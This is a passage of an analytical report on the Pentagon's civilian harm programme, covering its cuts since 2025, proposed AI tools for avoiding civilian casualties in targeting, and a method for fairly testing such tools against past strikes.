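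By late 2024 parts of the plan were in operation. The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) describes how Central Command brought two new kinds of analyst into targeting for Operation Poseidon Archer, its strikes on the Houthis in Yemen. Some studied the civilian environment, and others formed a "red team" to challenge the planners' assumptions. The command had also held its first interview under the new programme with someone American forces had harmed. Neither step tested the estimates, and none of the studies the Center reported for the year to September 2025 compared forecasts with outcomes.

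The work was already late before the change of administration. The main policy, DoDI 3000.17, came out more than a year late and delayed everything that depended on it. The Department of War Inspector General found that the plan's steering committee did not name the offices responsible for each of its 133 actions until December 2024. By February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the 11 objectives and partly completed the other four. The shared database of civilian harm was due to begin operating that October, but some officials who spoke to Hunke and colleagues doubted it would be fully ready in time and worried that rushing it would make it less useful.

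### Cuts since 2025 and what remains

In February 2025 the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the Secretary of the Army separately proposed major changes to the programme. The Department of War Inspector General found that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had not announced a decision by April 2026, although cuts to the programme had already begun.

| Part of the programme | Purpose | Known state in 2026 |
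|---|---|---|
| Steering committee | Directing the work across the department | No longer meets |
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | Training, advice and new tools | Nine staff, down from about 40 |
| Central Command's civilian harm team | Reducing and assessing harm in the Middle East | One person, down from ten |
| Shared database | Keeping standard records of harm | Cancelled before its first use |
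| DoDI 3000.17 | Rules for preventing and assessing harm | Still in force |
| Annual casualty report | Publishing the official count | Still appears |

The administration wanted to close the Center but needed Congress to change the law first, an official told Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Pentagon sent Congress a proposal to repeal the law in May 2025, according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the head of the Army that cutting off the money already broke the law. An analysis in Just Security also concludes this, though the inspector general did not go that far. The Pentagon's policy chief replied that reviews were under way and did not agree that he needed a plan to ensure compliance.

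The remaining staff have little access to major cases. Officials told The Intercept that the Center could not investigate the Minab school strike (*Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, 2026). After American forces attacked Venezuela in January 2026, Airwars found that the responsible command had no way to receive the group's casualty reports. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said he knew of one active civilian casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions used in Iran. He also said that the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools (The Intercept, 2026). The cancelled database could have helped staff compare such reports with military records, but someone would still have had to investigate them.

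Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the previous year. That is plausible, since it was meant to include real-time maps of where civilians were, but it never ran at full strength long enough for anyone to measure its effect.

Senior officers had advised Hegseth to keep the Pentagon's civilian-protection programme, Rose and Allam (2026) reported in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*. At the end of August, Bowman and Fadel (2026) reported in *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* that the Pentagon was considering restoring part of it after this internal resistance. When an international group on protecting civilians met at NATO headquarters in September, the United States, which had co-founded the group, sent no delegation, Allam and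 Rose (2026) reported in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*.

### AI tools for the blind spots

Several of the proposed uses of AI address errors that the casualty formula cannot correct. CNA proposes alerts about passers-by and changes since the estimate, and software that detects when a crew has lost the vehicle it was following and started following a similar one. CNA also thinks that a program that modelled normal civilian life might have detected signs of aid work before the Kabul strike. But if its developers had trained it on analysts' judgements, it might just as easily have learned to classify a man loading containers as a bomber.

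In June 2025, Palantir engineers showed Air & Space Forces Magazine a tool the company had built for checking no-strike data. The software searches a circle around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and other civilian places. It always checks the global no-strike list, which can be out of date, and users can add other sources, such as phone locations, recent photographs or aid groups' reports. Optional AI tools can detect civilians moving through the area, and an officer confirms or rejects each detection.

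The extra sources could reveal outdated entries like the one for the Minab school, but the user chooses both the sources and the radius. At Hawija, a search within 60 metres would have missed most of the area that the stored explosives endangered. Palantir's engineers described what the tool can do but gave no test results showing how many civilian places it misses.

In the annual report, the Department of War describes two tools that the Center developed. One adds a layer of civilian information to the map in the Maven Smart System. An official told The Intercept that it gave civilians a "better layer of protection", but no published test supports this.

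The other tool, an AI assistant, does have a published result. The Center connected its reference material to AskSage, an AI platform the Army uses, and tried a version inside Maven during an exercise called Scarlet Dragon. Civilian affairs staff took 97% less time to validate information about the civilian environment. The department's wording suggests that they were checking information about places and people, although The Intercept's term for the work, "civilian assessments", could suggest reviews of past strikes. The department gives no accuracy figure, so it is unclear whether staff missed more errors when they worked faster.

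#### Recognising humanitarian emblems

Software could also warn a crew about a red cross, a red crescent or an aid group's logo. CNA reports that Australian military field experiments showed the value of such warnings, but gives no error rates. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* reports that the Pentagon does not specifically require targeting software to recognise aid workers. It proposes pass-or-fail tests in which the software must not recommend a strike when a protected emblem is present. Commanders would also have to confirm before deployment that the software works with the aid groups and conditions in their region.

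Aid convoys can resemble military ones because both may use armoured vehicles, guarded compounds and constant radio contact. Fighters may also misuse a humanitarian emblem. A warning should therefore lead to another check, since it does not establish who is in the vehicle.

These tests would help with only some strikes. If drones can see an emblem on 40% of aid vehicles and the software recognises 95% of those emblems, it will identify 38% of the vehicles. The software would not have helped the families at Tokhar or Mosul al-Jadida, who had no emblem. A crew that took a missing emblem as evidence of a military target could put more civilians in danger.

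#### Matching reports to strikes

Software could help reviewers match a witness's account to a particular strike. It could search different spellings of a place name, which might have connected "Siha" with "Sihah", and rank the possible strikes by time and distance. Lewis told PBS that the military could make better estimates by combining its video and intelligence with information from outside groups. He said the military was already trying to do this but could do it better.

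Precise locations would make it much easier to match a report to a strike. If 200 strikes hit a city of 100 square kilometres over ten days, a search within one kilometre and a two-day period will find an average of about 1.3 unrelated strikes. Within 300 metres, the average falls to 0.1. If several strikes remain possible, the software should show them all to the reviewer, because too many possible matches is not evidence that the report is false.

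### Objections to protective AI

One danger is false reassurance. If there is a 30% chance that civilians are in a building and the software detects them 60% of the time, the chance that they are there after no alert is:

(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7) ≈ 15%

This assumes that the software never raises a false alarm. If the people are in a basement and the software would detect them only 10% of the time, the chance is still 28%. Developers can reduce the danger by having the software distinguish "no civilians detected" from "unable to see inside". The commander can then ask for another source of information or treat the building as occupied.

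Another objection is that commanders will use the time they save to carry out more strikes. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the speed AI offers is in tension with a thorough assessment of who is nearby. In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) notes that operators given more time to review each target can process fewer. A tool that halves the time for a basic check could let the same staff approve twice as many targets, or examine the same number more carefully. That choice rests with the command, which can set a minimum review time and limit how many targets each person handles.

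David Deptula, the retired general who welcomed such tools for smaller wars, thinks they would not apply in a war with China, where American forces might face tens of thousands of targets a day. He expects the most important commanders to be in deep bunkers, far from civilians, but he also expects strikes on infrastructure, which civilians often live near and depend on. A Pentagon official told the magazine that jamming could send weapons off course in such a war, and that even a small reduction in harm would be worthwhile.

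That number of strikes would also make it difficult to review each one separately. The Center commissioned a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation, which concluded that a large war may require assessing harm across a whole area rather than incident by incident. Investigating a random sample of strikes would be one way to do this.

Operators may also defer to the machine. Palantir's engineers say that their software informs the officer, who makes the decision, but that is little protection if the officer nearly always agrees with the software. Wolf argues that a force must check an AI system at every stage, including the choice of who counts as a lawful target, which characteristics the software looks for and how it finds the person. If "changes phones often" is a poor sign of being a fighter, removing it from the system is better than expecting an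 operator to notice each mistake it causes.

Trainers can measure how often operators defer to the software by planting known errors in an exercise. If the software gives 100 recommendations, ten of them deliberately wrong, and operators reject only two of the ten, human review has caught 20% of the errors. Trainers could then see whether operators catch more when they have more time, or when they must record their own judgement before seeing the software's recommendation.

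### A fair test of a targeting tool

A fair test would begin with tools that warn of civilians, because researchers could run them on past strikes. They could give the software only the data that planners had before each strike and see whether it would have warned them. The test should include only strikes that the developers did not use to build the tool. Using past strikes also avoids withholding a live warning about children from a crew for the sake of an experiment, which would be wrong.

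Researchers would choose strikes at random from a complete log, whether or not anyone had reported casualties. Investigators would then visit the sites and interview witnesses without knowing what the planners or the software had predicted. If they cannot reach a site, they could interview people by telephone or use an independent dataset, though the lack of a report from a monitoring group would not prove that a strike harmed no civilians. Lewis told PBS that the military objects to some of this work because of the cost and the risk to its troops. Local organisations could do part of the work, or investigators could wait until the fighting has moved on, as Khan and Gopal did in Iraq.

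Investigators must include the strike sites they cannot reach in their results. If they sample 100 strikes, reach 70 of the sites and find civilian harm at 14, the rate for the full sample could be anywhere from 14% to 44%. Assuming there was no harm at the other 30 gives 14%, the lowest possible rate.

The sample needs enough strikes in poorly observed places, where the recording probability is likely to be lowest. In an invented campaign of 1,000 strikes, 800 hit places that drones and reporters can observe well, and 200 hit crowded districts that they cannot. Investigators visit 100 sites of each kind and find harm at five of the well-observed sites and 30 of the crowded ones. Because they visited one in eight of the well-observed sites and one in two of the crowded ones, they multiply the five by eight and the 30 by two. The table applies the same weights to the software's warnings.

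| | Well observed | Poorly observed | All strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Strikes that harmed civilians | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Harmful strikes with a warning | 32 | 18 | 50 |
| Harmful strikes missed | 20% | 70% | 50% |
| Harmless strikes with a warning | 40 | 14 | 54 |

The software classifies 896 of the 1,000 strikes correctly, or 89.6%. A program that never gave a warning would classify 900 correctly. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of such a tool, and a developer should report missed harm and false alarms separately for each kind of place. The tool here might be useful on open roads but unsafe to rely on in crowded districts. Because of sampling error, the estimate of 100 harmful strikes could also be too high or too low by about a third.

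Replaying old strikes cannot show how crews will react to the warnings. To test that, a command could introduce the tool to its units in random order and compare units that have it with units still waiting. It would have to count total civilian harm as well as harm per strike, because units with the tool might attack more often. It should also log the attacks that crews call off. Houston Cantwell, for example, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that in 2010, when he was an F-16 pilot, he and his wingman decided not to bomb buildings in an Afghan town from which fighters were shooting at an American convoy, and that a gunship dealt with the fighters 15 minutes later.

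Each log entry would have to include the software version, what it recommended, what the operator saw and whether the operator agreed. Without such entries, investigators would be unable to tell whether AI had played a part, as the command was in the al-Rawi case. Just Security proposes that Congress require the Pentagon to disclose which targeting algorithms were involved in incidents of civilian harm, even if they only supported a human decision. A fair comparison would need the same information about strikes that harmed nobody.

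The Pentagon could publish the error rates without revealing the classified weapon radii or the location of each strike. It would also need to repeat the test when the software changes or the war moves to a new place, because a tool that works in villages may miss families sheltering in a city.
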